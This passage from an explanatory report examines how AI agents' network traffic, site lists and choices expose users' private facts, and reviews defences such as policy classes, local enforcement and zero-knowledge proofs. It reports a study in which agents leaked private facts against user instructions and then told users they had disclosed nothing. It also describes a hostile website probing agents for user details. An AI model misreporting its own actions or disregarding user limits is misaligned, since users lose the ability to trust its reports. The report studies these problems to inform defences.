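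Estimates of how much site names reveal could rise as language models get better at guessing requests from them. When Jeong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.1 as the guesser, the score for meaning rose from 0.52 to 0.57, an increase within the margin of error for 20 requests. Today's models are much stronger than either, but a better guesser cannot recover a detail that the list of sites doesn't contain.

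### Why an agent can expose more than a person browsing

A person researching a disease might read three or four pages in between checking email and football scores. An agent researching the same disease contacts dozens of sites, many of them related, within a short time. This gives an observer many clues about one subject, with less unrelated browsing mixed in.

Visiting more sites also weakens partial protection. Suppose that five of the sites on the man's list would each reveal his disease, and that encryption hides each site's name with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all five names stay hidden is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If he had visited just one of those sites himself, the chance of its name staying hidden would have been 80%.

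The comparison with people is plausible, but Jeong and colleagues did not measure it, since all their traces came from agents. A person who spends an evening reading about one disease could leave an equally revealing list.

Agents also make it easy to repeat a task. The man might set his agent to check for new trial results every morning. If an observer had a 20% chance of recognising the task each day, independent of the other days, they would have an 89% chance of recognising it at least once in ten days. The real figure could be lower, because whatever hides the task on one day might hide it every day.

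The third difference is that an observer can run the same agent software and collect examples of its traffic by giving it a list of tasks. Researchers who study people's browsing have to recruit volunteers or simulate the browsing, and simulation can fail badly. In the 2022 Tor study, a classifier trained on automated visits was nearly useless on real ones.

Song and colleagues had agents browse ten websites in 15 different styles, such as a bargain hunter's or a fast skimmer's, and collected about 800,000 labelled recordings of the traffic without recruiting anyone. A classifier then identified the style from packet sizes and timing with about 84% accuracy. But each style came from written instructions to a language model, and real people's habits are probably less distinct. An ordinary agent may also not reproduce its user's habits at all. Someone who reads slowly and distrusts adverts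 could have an agent that does neither, so using an agent to browse may hide those habits.

### What makes agents less exposed

Running the agent in a data centre gives the most protection against an internet provider, but none against the AI provider. Some agents that run on the user's machine get part of this protection. Li and colleagues observed that Claude Code passes web searches to the servers that run its model, so a search mainly adds traffic between the user's machine and the AI provider. When the agent fetches a page, the user's machine still does the look-ups and downloads.

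Shared delivery networks also help conceal which site an agent visits when the site hides its name with ECH. Only a minority of sites do so, so the table treats site names as visible.

Running several tasks at once makes the list harder to interpret. In the decoy test by Jeong and colleagues, even one extra task made the request harder to guess. They generated the decoys to mislead an observer, so a user's own mix of tasks might hide each request less well. It would hide them better if the observer could not tell where one task ended and another began.

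Frequent model changes can make an observer's training data outdated. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two models built on the same base, one of which had extra training in science. Their classifier almost never missed either one, so further training alone can change a model's traffic. That helps an observer identify the model, but an update could also confuse a classifier trained on the old version. Even changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, lowered accuracy in identifying models from 93% to between 75% and 89%.

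Changing the model offers little protection if the observer can read site names, because the agent still has to visit sites about the subject.

Accuracy has usually fallen when researchers moved from laboratory conditions to new ones, such as smart-home devices in another country or teams of agents that shared their work differently. Methods that rely on traffic shape are likely to lose the most accuracy, because networks, software and page designs all change the pattern. Methods that rely on site names should lose less, because a name means much the same on any network. But a home connection would still mix the sites the agent visits with the rest of the household's browsing, and the main tests by Jeong and colleagues left out that noise.

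### Where the three comparisons break down

The most useful warning comes from website fingerprinting, where most alarms are false when the target is rare, even if the error rate is low. The same problem arises with agents when someone searches a large population for one kind of task. It matters less to an observer interested in one particular user, because that user may already be much more likely than average to have the private goal.

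Fingerprinting also requires recordings of each page in advance, whereas an observer with a list of site names can use a language model to guess at subjects nobody was looking for. Fingerprinting's low success rates when there are many possible pages are therefore a poor guide to how much a visible list of sites would reveal.

The comparison with smart homes works for specialised agents, whose purpose can reveal something about the user. But most people will probably use general-purpose agents, which have no fixed function to infer.

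That could change if general-purpose agents start handing parts of a task to specialised ones. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) found that the type of task could be identified at an early stage from records of which agents contact which, without any message content. One of its tests used only eight types of task and traffic generated by a statistical model, so it is better evidence that such a leak is possible than of how large it would be. If the man's request passed from a general assistant to a clinic's booking agent and then to a pharmacy's, it would leave a sequence much like the one that several smart-home devices leave when somebody comes home.

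Less detailed electricity meter readings can hide a lot, because a three-minute use of a kettle disappears into a daily total. Site names can't be added together in this way, so a daily list of the sites an agent visited would still include the patients' charity. Recording traffic at longer intervals would therefore hide its pattern far better than its subject.

The other lesson from meters is that encryption does not protect a record from its authorised recipient, and it applies fully to agents. An employer that decrypts staff traffic and an AI provider that runs the agent can both read the record, as the electricity company can, although a user can change AI provider more easily than a household can change its meter.

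### What an agent's choices reveal to websites

A website is at the other end of the encrypted connection, so its operator can see what the agent does there and may also be able to tell that the visitor is an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The study's detector recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's recognised one.

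Two studies from late 2026 found that an agent's choices can also disclose facts about its user. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on six models. The agent learned a private fact on one website and then carried out a task on another, under instructions from the user not to share personal details. It could always complete the task without disclosing the fact, yet in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions it chose the option that matched the fact. When the agent held a different fact, it chose that option 1.2% of the time.

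The agent disclosed the private information in 56.7% of the sessions where it had noted that it must not share it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

The rate varied greatly with the kind of fact. The table shows the increase over agents that had not learned the fact.

| Kind of private fact | Average increase in disclosure |
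|---|---|
| Personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items | 73 to 96 percentage points |
| Sensitive affiliations, reading interests and sources of credit | 54 to 58 percentage points |
| Which bank, health provider or other service holds an account | 3 to 14 percentage points |

Based on these results, the man's agent would probably not reveal which clinic he attends, but might well reveal his occupation or that he had been reading about a sensitive subject. The test websites were simple and invented, and the agents kept their full history in memory as they moved between sites. Shahriar and colleagues warn that agents may behave differently on real websites or if they clear their memory more often.

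Unlike the website in AgentTell, the one Liang and colleagues studied was hostile and actively probed the agent to find out what it was working on. It recovered the main concepts in a request with an F1 of 0.89 and facts in the user's profile with an F1 of 0.80. Those scores exclude cases in which the website obtained nothing usable (6% in one set of tasks and 17% in the other). The researchers had also arranged for pages that the agents usually visited to lead to the hostile site, so a real hostile site would have far fewer opportunities.

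Four existing defences lowered these scores by at most 0.03, because they scan for private text leaving the agent and the agent sent none. Liang and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the agent downloads everything a page links to and makes its choice privately. This reduced both scores to 0.39 but required more than four times as many page downloads.

In the same study, the method based on site names scored only 0.08 on traits. The two measures differ, but the gap suggests that a website that can test an agent's reactions may learn more about the user than an internet provider that only watches traffic. An internet provider that saw only site names would not see the agent's choices. A content delivery network or an employer that decrypts traffic could see them, because they appear in the requests for individual pages.

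### One session or several months, a colleague or a state

A single session can reveal what someone wants that day. Months of records could reveal longer-lasting facts, although the measured gain from more sessions is modest. When Jeong and colleagues increased the number of sessions from three to seven, the average score for demographic traits rose from 0.39 to 0.45, and for occupational traits from 0.68 to 0.73. Zhang and colleagues also guessed occupations better when they observed more of the agents a person used. Neither study followed anyone for months.

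Long records also make it easier to link a person's activity under different names. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier research in which as few as four sites could single out most users in real browsing data, and other work in which the patterns of sites people visited stayed recognisable for years. Removing names from a log of sites would therefore not make it anonymous. Users might be harder to recognise from an agent's traffic, because the agent's choice of sites depends on search results as well as the user's habits, but this needs testing.

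Exposure depends as much on who holds the records as on how long a period they cover. Chen examined eleven systems that companies use to manage requests to AI models, and at least six can record who used which model and when, without storing the content of the requests. One of them, OpenRouter, lets every member of an organisation see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests, so a curious employee may need no special access. Another, LiteLLM, never deletes its spending records by default.

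An employee who looked at such a log would see little about the subject of any request. But a colleague, unlike a stranger with the same log, may already know that the man has taken several mornings off for hospital appointments. A state can learn much more if its laws allow it to identify the customer behind a network address, demand records from several companies, and compare them with travel, payment or medical data.

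That other information can make a flag much more reliable. When one task in 1,000 was a real case, a flag from the imaginary detector in the first section was right about 8% of the time. If other evidence has already raised the chance to 20% for a particular person, the precision formula gives about 96% for the same flag, provided that the detector's errors are unrelated to that evidence. A state that held the man's prescription records could learn from them that he has multiple sclerosis, but his agent's traffic could also show that he was thinking of changing his treatment.

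## Would sorting agent traffic into a few broad classes expose less?

Under a system of policy classes, each task gets one label from a short list, such as "shopping", "research" or "software work", and each class limits what an agent may do. The overseer learns the label and whether the agent stayed within the limits, but not which sites it visited. This could expose far less about the user, but only if the details behind the labels are deleted and the labels don't accumulate under one person's name.

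The "research" class might let an agent read public pages and download files, but not spend money, log in to accounts or send one site more than a set number of requests a minute. The overseer would record "research, within limits" for both the man with multiple sclerosis and a student reading about medieval ships. The closest precedents for this approach come from smart-home devices, online advertising and network management.

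### How much a label can reveal

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit about a person halves the number of people it could be. A label from *k* classes carries, on average, at most:

information per label = log₂(*k*) bits

Sorting each task's traffic into one of eight classes reveals at most 3 bits per task, or 60 bits over 20 tasks. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion, so eleven labels could in principle identify someone. A list of sites reveals much more, since one name from a million equally likely sites carries about 20 bits and a research agent contacts dozens of sites per task.

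Whether the agent stayed within its limits is another yes-or-no answer, but it adds little information if breaches are rare. If agents break a limit in 1% of tasks, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average.

Real labels carry less than the three-bit maximum for eight classes because people use some classes far more than others. If 70% of tasks were "research" and the other seven classes shared the rest equally, the average label would carry about 1.7 bits. *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (Jha, Leonardi and colleagues, 2023) found that 99.3% of 268 volunteers had visited a site in the most popular category, search engines, so that label would distinguish almost nobody. Labels also repeat, so if somebody's agent writes software every weekday, Thursday's label adds very little to Wednesday's. A string of labels identifies a person only if the observer has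 another record to match it with.

A small class exposes its few users much more than a large one does, and the average doesn't show this. A label that applies to one task in 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information when it appears.

Bits measure only how much a label narrows the possibilities, so a label with few bits can still reveal something private. The man's employer already knows who he is. If his record showed "health" every morning for a month, the employer would learn something the man wanted to hide, even though the class covers every disease. Sorting traffic by what the agent does, such as reading, buying or writing code, instead of by subject would largely avoid this problem.

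### Devices that declare what they need

The oldest of the three precedents is an internet standard for simple devices. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, also known as RFC 8520, describe how a device can tell a network which connections it needs. For a light bulb, it works like this:

1. The bulb joins the network and gives it a web address.
2. A program on the local network fetches a file from that address, where the manufacturer has listed the connections the bulb needs. Usually this is one service that lets an app control it.
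3. The program turns the list into rules for the router or switch.
4. The router blocks everything else, so a hijacked bulb cannot contact a news site or the fridge.

The rules apply inside the home, and no outside overseer receives a record of what the bulb did. But Lear and colleagues warn that the declaration's web address shows what the device is, which could help an observer identify people when combined with other information. They also warn that a device may misreport what it is, and advise against giving it extra access based on a declaration the network cannot verify.

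The standard excludes general-purpose computers, because their manufacturers cannot foresee which connections the owner will want. A personal research agent has the same problem.

Policy classes are meant to avoid this problem by limiting kinds of action instead of destinations. But while a router can check a destination, it usually cannot detect whether an agent has logged in or spent money. Encryption hides those actions, so somebody closer to the agent has to check them.

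### Broad interests in place of browsing history

Google's attempts to replace detailed tracking with broad labels are the best evidence on whether such labels identify people, because researchers could test them on real browsing histories. Advertisers have long tracked people across sites with third-party cookies, small files that let a company with content on many sites recognise the same browser on each. In 2020 Google proposed a replacement called FLoC, in which the browser would put its user in a group with similar browsing habits each week and show advertisers only the group's number. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), Google claimed that nobody could use the number to fingerprint a user, because "thousands of users" would share it.

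That was true of a single week's number but not of a sequence of them. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) tested the method on a year of browsing from more than 90,000 American devices. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks, and 95% were after four. Google's trial had 33,872 groups, so each weekly number could carry up to about 15 bits of information, five times as much as a label from eight classes.

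The trial blocked about 2.3% of the groups because their members visited sensitive sites, including medical ones, unusually often. Berke and Calacci found that the groups revealed race and income no better than chance. The main danger was that companies could use the group numbers to track individuals.

In early 2022, Google replaced FLoC with a system called Topics, which released much less information. The browser matched each site a person visited to one of 349 topics (later 469) and chose the top five each week. A website could request one of those five for each of the past three weeks. The browser substituted a random topic 5 per cent of the time. Two websites could receive different topics for the same person in the same week, which made it harder for them to match their records.

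Three studies tested whether two websites could still match them.

| Study | People | Topics observed | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 1,000 simulated people, based on 268 real ones | Many weeks' worth | Up to 15–17% |
| Beugin and McDaniel | 1,207 real people in Germany | One, two or three | 2%, 3% or 4% |
| Carey and colleagues, mostly at Google | 10 million real people | Eight | Under 3% |

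The percentages are not directly comparable, because it is much harder to pick the right person out of 10 million than out of 1,000. The success rate of just under 3% in Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, would mean almost 300,000 correct matches if the websites tried to match everyone, but the other 97% would be wrong. Jha and colleagues' method matched a profile only when it was unique, so fewer than 0.2% of its results were false positives, but it needed about 25 to 30 weeks of topics to build good profiles.

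Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, object that nobody outside Google can check a result based on its private data. They used public data from 2018. In any week, at least 93% of the 1,207 people had a unique set of five topics. Yet three observations were enough to match only 4% of them, because each website saw only one topic a week. This limit gave real protection, but the protection weakened over time. About half of the people kept at least three of their five topics from one week to the next, so patient observers could gradually reconstruct the set.

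The list of topics left out sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. Beugin and McDaniel point out that this doesn't guarantee those subjects stay hidden, because a topic on the list may be correlated with a sensitive one. They also report that Google changed the system to favour narrower topics after advertisers complained that ones such as "News" were too general to be useful. Someone overseeing agents might likewise find "research" too vague and ask for "medical research".

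Few companies used Topics. Google decided to keep supporting third-party cookies (Fortune, 2024), which left advertisers with little reason to switch. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire Topics, citing "low levels of adoption", according to PPC Land. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, found that use of most of Google's new advertising tools was already falling before the announcement, while 75% of the websites they studied still used ordinary third-party cookies. Overseers of agents would likewise probably use detailed lists of sites if they could still get them, and broad labels would then only add to what they knew.

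### A class mark for agent traffic

Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class, a proposal from two engineers at the internet provider Comcast, applies a label to agents' traffic directly. Its purpose is to stop agents' messages from waiting behind large downloads, not to catch misuse. But a mark that earns faster service invites false claims, so Narayanan Nair and Kurup (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, also had to work out how to check it:

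1. A gateway, a program through which an organisation channels its agents' traffic, marks the traffic using a six-bit field that internet packets already carry.
2. The router lets each new marked connection into a small trial lane while it watches the first few packets.
3. A classifier compares the connection with what the designers expect of an agent. It uses the connection's duration, speed, timing and balance of data sent and received, along with the gateway's count of the steps in the agent's chain of tool calls.
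4. A connection that passes gets a fast lane with a fixed limit on total traffic. One that fails has to wait behind ordinary traffic.

The router never decrypts anything. The tests used only one agent class, so the mark distinguished agent traffic from all other traffic but did not sort it by task.

In a simulated rush of agent and human traffic, the scheme cut agents' average waiting time by 98% compared with a standard setup with no separate class for them, but people's traffic waited 12% longer. Most of the gain came from giving agents their own queue. On a real Linux system with only honest traffic, the scheme did no better than the standard setup.

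The checks were less reliable than the queues. In simulation, the classifier accepted about 30% of false claims with the gateway's count and 46% without it. On the Linux system, which had no gateway count, it caught all 100 false claims that behaved like bulk downloads but none of the 30 that resembled agent traffic. After training on a local network, the classifier accepted every human and bulk connection when the researchers added delays typical of long-distance links, and retraining only partly fixed this.

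All the traffic in these tests was synthetic, generated by Narayanan Nair and Kurup from the same published statistics that inspired the scheme's design. They acknowledge that the results show how the scheme works if agents behave as those statistics describe, but don't show that agents behave that way.

For each connection, the gateway sends the classifier a 23-byte record containing the source and destination addresses, the starting time, the class and the number of steps. The class takes up one byte. Even if a label hid the agent's destination, checking the label would therefore record it. This matters less for privacy within one organisation, whose network already handles the addresses, than it would if an outside overseer did the checking.

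Limiting total traffic in the fast lane was the most reliable safeguard. It protected other users even when false claims got through, and it required no information about what anyone was doing.

### Objections to policy classes

Labelling a task with a broad class does not remove its network metadata, so the man's internet provider would still see his agent contact the patients' charity, whatever the label. How much privacy he gains depends on who assigns the label and what they do with the information they used to choose it.

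| Who assigns the label | What they need to see | Effect on the man's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider that runs the agent | The whole task, which it already has | Better: the overseer gets a label instead of a log |
| Employer's gateway | Site names, and page contents if it decrypts traffic | Little change unless it deletes them, and colleagues may see them first |
| Internet provider | Site names, or the size and timing of the data | Little change unless it deletes them |
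| Software on his own laptop | The whole task, without sending it anywhere | Better with respect to the overseer, but the internet provider still sees the sites |

Promising to delete the details protects people less than never collecting them, because outsiders can rarely check that a company has kept its promise. Still, it would be a real improvement for an AI provider to send an overseer a label instead of a full log.

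Another possible objection is that checking labels requires the details they were meant to replace. Traffic patterns alone are a poor substitute, since the methods that Li and colleagues tested often confused similar tasks. Inspectors could estimate how often labels were wrong by examining a random 1% of tasks in full, but someone who ran 100 tasks would probably have at least one examined. Checking only the limits would be less intrusive, because a cap on spending or on requests to one site does not depend on what the task is about. A cryptographic signature would not show that a label is accurate because, as Narayanan Nair and Kurup point out, it can prove who sent the traffic but not what the traffic does.

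Broad classes will miss misuse that looks ordinary. An agent writing malicious code would be labeled "software work" and might never exceed a limit. This is a serious weakness, but monitoring of encrypted traffic often misses malicious code too. Classes would be better at catching an agent that does something its class forbids, such as a shopping agent that starts attacking a website. But they would give investigators much less evidence, because a label doesn't show which site an agent attacked or what it took.

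Innocent tasks will sometimes break the limits too. The man's agent might finish its comparison by booking an appointment at a clinic, which involves logging in and perhaps paying. Either the agent has to change class first, which gives the overseer two labels instead of one, or the booking causes a false alarm. Wider limits would prevent many of these alarms but also let more misuse through.

People who intend harm may choose a false label. No scheme can prevent this entirely, but lying gains them little if an unverified label brings no extra access. A label should therefore not give an agent much freedom unless somebody has checked it. Lear and colleagues give similar advice about devices.

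### The choices that decide the outcome

The number of classes matters, but so does the number of labels that somebody can link to one person. Carey and colleagues proved a limit on how often an observer can correctly name a randomly chosen person from a record:

chance of success ≤ (1/*n*) × Σₒ maxᵢ *P*(*i*, *o*)

Here *n* is the number of people, *o* runs over all the records a person could produce, and *P*(*i*, *o*) is the chance that person *i* produces record *o*. No probability is greater than 1, so the sum cannot be greater than the number of possible records. With *t* labels from *k* classes, there are *kᵗ* possible records, so the limit is *kᵗ*/*n*. The table applies this to a town of 100,000 people.

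| Labels linked to one person | 4 classes | 8 classes | 32 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 1% | 33% | No guarantee |
| 10 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, not that the observer will succeed. The other figures are also upper limits, and real success rates would usually be much lower because labels are uneven and repetitive. The figures assume that the observer has only the labels. A network address or account name stored with them could identify the person immediately.

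Doubling the number of classes from 8 to 16 increases each label from three bits to four. Keeping labels for twice as long doubles the maximum total number of bits. Storing labels for a long time can therefore undo the benefit of using few classes, as FLoC's weekly numbers showed.

An overseer can prevent this build-up by deleting labels after a few days or by filing them under a random code that changes daily. If it only wants to know how common breaches are, it can keep totals for each class and no individual records. With any of these methods, however, nobody could connect small breaches by the same agent over several weeks, which is how a patient attacker might work. As a compromise, the overseer could link labels only for agents that have already broken a limit.

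Someone must still decide who may ask for more than the label. If an agent starts attacking websites, investigators will need to know which ones, so somebody has to keep the details for at least a short time. The AI provider or the user could keep them and release them only for a named agent, after a specific breach and with approval from a court or another independent body. A looser rule could let exceptions become routine, as happened with Sacramento's electricity records.

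## Could rules be enforced on the user's own device or network instead?

Under local enforcement, a program on the user's own device or network checks an agent's behaviour and blocks anything that breaks the rules, so outsiders receive little or no information. This would avoid one problem with policy classes, because software on a laptop can see the whole task and check a label without sending the details to anyone else. The standard RFC 8520 already works this way for smart-home devices such as light bulbs. Local enforcement for agents could take any of three forms.

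| Form | What the check can see | What leaves the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the device | Potentially everything the agent does | Nothing, unless somebody collects the software's log |
| Gateway on the home or office network | Destinations, timing and amounts of data; contents only if it decrypts them | Nothing extra |
| Cryptographic proof | The device sees everything, the overseer only the proof | A proof that the agent obeyed the rule |

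Like policy classes, none of these hides the agent's ordinary traffic from the user's internet provider.

### Software on the device

Software has to detect an agent before it can enforce rules on it. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for unapproved agents on company Windows laptops. Every hour it reads records that Windows already keeps, such as running programs, open connections, recent domain look-ups and installed software. It doesn't read prompts or conversations, and the scan sends nothing over the network. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but lets the agent continue. An employer could pass the findings to software that blocks programs.

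A program on the device can check only which tool is in use and whether it is connected to an AI model, whereas Canale and Soulis think traffic analysis comes too close to reading the content.

They also argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. An agent may keep a connection open to a model and run commands on the laptop, and a script may do the same with a server that supplies software packages. A detector that ignores which server is at the other end has to flag both or neither. Agent Detector therefore combines behavioural evidence with a list of 184 entries for known AI services.

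The test used one workstation, 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which behaved exactly like agents. The table shows what each detector flagged in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
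| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score comes from so few tests that the true recall could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The setup also favored the detector, because Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing its mistakes on the same tests, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent.

An hourly scan would do worse. In a separate test, only 15 of 40 scans at random moments caught an agent that worked intermittently. Some AI services share addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector can recognise them only while Windows remembers the domain look-up, which was never more than five minutes in the tests. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept one connection to such a service open for an hour. Each scan took about 0.15 seconds, so an employer could easily run it more often.

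The employee still loses some privacy. The detector writes its findings to a log that the employer collects, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly entries add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. The man's log might show that he ran a general-purpose agent at ten on Tuesday, but not why. If he used an agent made for people with multiple sclerosis, its name alone could reveal his condition.

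Software on the device can also collect far more. Agent Detector runs with the highest privileges and briefly reads parts of other programs' memory, keeping only a few settings, but an employer could install a program that kept everything. The employee's privacy therefore depends on the program's design and on the law. French employers, for example, must tell staff about such a tool beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Elsewhere, the scan may run without notice. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's guidance for its own agent-discovery tool, according to which users "are not notified or affected".

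### A gateway on the network

A home router or office firewall can block destinations and limit how much data an agent sends. Its main advantage over software on the user's laptop is that an agent that takes over the laptop can switch off the software, but would also have to break into the router to change its rules. The protection ends when the laptop leaves the building.

At home, the man could set these rules himself and report nothing. At work, the check would run on his employer's gateway rather than on his own device or network.

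Encryption limits what a gateway can enforce. It hides log-ins and payments, and it can also hide domain look-ups, which may stop the gateway from filtering sites by name. APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) describes how network operators have resisted encrypted look-ups for this reason. Some operators must filter, since US law requires school networks to block adult content.

Mozilla tried a compromise in which a network could signal its Firefox browser to go back to unencrypted look-ups. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, object that this let every local network silently turn off encryption. They wanted a gateway that could use cryptographic tools to enforce a rule without reading the traffic.

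### Proving a bill without showing the readings

Zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved. They are well suited to electricity billing because the company can check that a bill is correct without learning when somebody boiled a kettle.

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) describes a system in which a household calculates its own electricity bill and proves it correct. For example, if electricity costs 30 pence a unit in the evening and 10 pence at night, a home that uses two units in the evening and five at night owes 110 pence.

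1. The company publishes its prices.
2. The meter puts each reading into a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes the number without showing it. It signs and numbers each commitment, and gives the household the readings.
3. The household's browser or phone calculates the bill.
4. It sends the company the total, the sealed readings and one extra number for checking them.
5. The company checks the signatures, makes sure no reading is missing and confirms that the sealed readings add up to 110 pence at its prices.

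The last check works because the company can do arithmetic on the sealed readings. A commitment to a reading *x* has the form *C* = *gˣhʳ*, where *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is a random secret. For the evening reading *x*₁ and the night reading *x*₂:

*C*₁³⁰ × *C*₂¹⁰ = *g*^(30*x*₁ + 10*x*₂) × *h*^(30*r*₁ + 10*r*₂)

The first exponent is the bill, and the second is the extra number the household sends. The company can calculate both sides and compare them. It cannot work out the readings, because other combinations would also cost 110 pence, such as one unit in the evening and eight at night, or three in the evening and two at night.

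This simple version needs no zero-knowledge proof, because the price depends only on the time. If the price rises once use passes a certain level, the rate would reveal something about the reading, so the household has to prove that it applied the right rate without disclosing which one.

The bill still reveals something about the readings, and how much depends on how often the company may ask for one. A company that demanded a bill every half hour could work out each reading from the price.

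Rial and Danezis also identify a weakness in their basic design. The company often supplies the meter, and it could rig the meter's random numbers in advance so that it could open the envelopes later. In a modified version, the household chooses the random numbers, which requires extra proofs.

Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2016), in *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited*, extended the system to several meters, so that a tenant with one meter in the flat and another in the laundry room can reveal a single total. They also stopped the proof from growing as the pricing formula became more complex. They note that the same approach could work for road tolls and pay-as-you-drive insurance, whose detailed readings reveal where someone has been.

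In their 2010 paper, Rial and Danezis blamed the Dutch deadlock over smart meters on the assumption that detailed billing has to invade privacy. Their system is strong evidence that it doesn't. Detecting electricity theft could require more disclosure, which their design allows if the household agrees.

An agent could use a similar system to prove that it had spent less than £50 without showing what it bought. But the system would need an equivalent of the meter, which is a tamper-resistant box on the cable that supplies the home. A laptop has no such device, and its owner could run a second agent without recording its activity.

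### Proving that encrypted traffic obeys a rule

A network gateway avoids part of that problem because all the traffic on its network passes through it. Grubbs and colleagues use this in their "zero-knowledge middlebox", a gateway that demands proofs about traffic it cannot read. With a list of blocked sites, it works like this:

1. The laptop joins the network and downloads the list.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to a domain resolver, as usual.
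3. For each look-up, it encrypts the site's name and creates a proof that the encrypted name is not on the list.
4. The gateway checks the proof and forwards the look-up. If the proof is missing or wrong, it blocks the look-up.

The resolver needs no changes and doesn't know that any of this is happening.

It is hard to stop the laptop from proving something about one name and sending another, because TLS 1.3 does not guarantee that encrypted data decrypts to only one text. Grubbs and colleagues showed that the messages the two machines exchange to set up the connection determine the encryption key, so the laptop can prove that it used the right one.

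In tests, opening a connection took about 14 seconds of extra calculation on a good processor, and each later proof took three to eight seconds. The laptop also had to store hundreds of megabytes of data. The gateway needed only 2–5 milliseconds to check a proof.

Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues (2024), in *Zombie*, made the method much faster. They tested it with a list of two million blocked domains.

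| Version of Zombie | Delay added to each look-up |
|---|---|
| Standard | 406 milliseconds |
| Laptop prepares part of the proof while idle | 256 milliseconds |
| Look-up goes first and the proof follows | None, but a forbidden look-up can get out before the gateway notices |

An ordinary look-up takes about 20 milliseconds. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues estimate that Zombie was about three times as fast as the 2022 system on the same hardware. The measured improvement is tenfold or more, but much of that comes from different hardware. They tested Zombie on a machine with 16 processor cores, so a cheap laptop could be slower.

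A delay of 256 milliseconds per domain would add 18 to 36 seconds to a task in which an agent visits 70 to 140 domains, if the look-ups ran one after another. Someone waiting for a research report could tolerate that. The gateway could check at most 380 proofs a second, enough for nearly 10,000 tasks an hour at 140 look-ups each, although adverts and trackers would add many more look-ups.

Checking what an agent sends is much slower. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues tested a rule that forbids sending five kinds of US identity or account number. Proving that a 2,000-byte message followed the rule took 6.4 seconds. At that rate, a two-megabyte file would take nearly two hours.

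The system also treats each packet separately, so it cannot yet enforce a rule that depends on earlier packets, such as a spending limit for the whole task. A gateway can count an agent's connections without a proof, but it cannot add up payments it cannot read. Some rules are also hard to write down. A program can check a name against a list, but nobody has a precise test for malicious code.

Grubbs and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not prevent leaks from timing and metadata. If the man looked up the charity at work, a proof could show that the charity was not on the blocked list without naming it. His agent would then connect to the charity's site, and the employer could usually read the name from that connection. The method therefore removes an employer's excuse for reading look-ups, but it fully protects the man only if the connection also hides the site's name and address.

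### Credentials that websites cannot link

A website often needs to know only that someone responsible stands behind an agent. An unlinkable credential can show this without letting the clinic and the charity discover that they had the same visitor. The basic technique is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. An agent could use it as follows:

1. The man's software picks a random number *m* and disguises it with another random number *r*.
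2. His AI company confirms that he has an account in good standing and signs the disguised number without seeing *m*.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on *m*.
4. The agent gives *m* and the signature to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

In the simplest version, the company publishes the numbers *n* and *e* and keeps a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original. All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by *n*:

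(*m* × *rᵉ*)ᵈ = *mᵈ* × *r*

Dividing by *r* leaves *mᵈ*, the company's signature on a number it has never seen. Real systems first scramble *m* so that nobody can forge new signatures from old ones. The agent uses a new number for each visit, so even if the company and all the websites pooled their records, the numbers would not show which visits were his.

The company can still limit abuse by issuing, say, 50 signatures per customer per day. Cloudflare proposed anonymous credentials for agents in October 2025 because, with its existing tools, blocking one attacker could mean blocking everyone on the same AI platform.

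Even with these credentials, a website could link a visitor's separate visits by their network address or timing. If the company that issued the credential has only a few customers, its name narrows down who the visitor could be. The website cannot recognise an abuser who comes back with a new number, so it has to rely on the daily limit. Customers could also sell their unused signatures.

In 2024 the IETF published Privacy Pass, a set of standards for credentials of this kind. Its 2026 work on agents has focused instead on Web Bot Auth, which identifies the service behind each request. Cloudflare's newer "Hashed User ID" also gives up some unlinkability so that a shop can recognise a returning account.

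### Users who remove the check

Anyone who controls a device can usually remove software from it. Canale and Soulis concede that a detector "cannot win against a determined local administrator", and they designed theirs for well-meaning employees. A company can take away employees' administrator rights and investigate any laptop that stops sending its hourly summary. Nobody can do that to a criminal's own computer, and a criminal's agent will not have a check built in.

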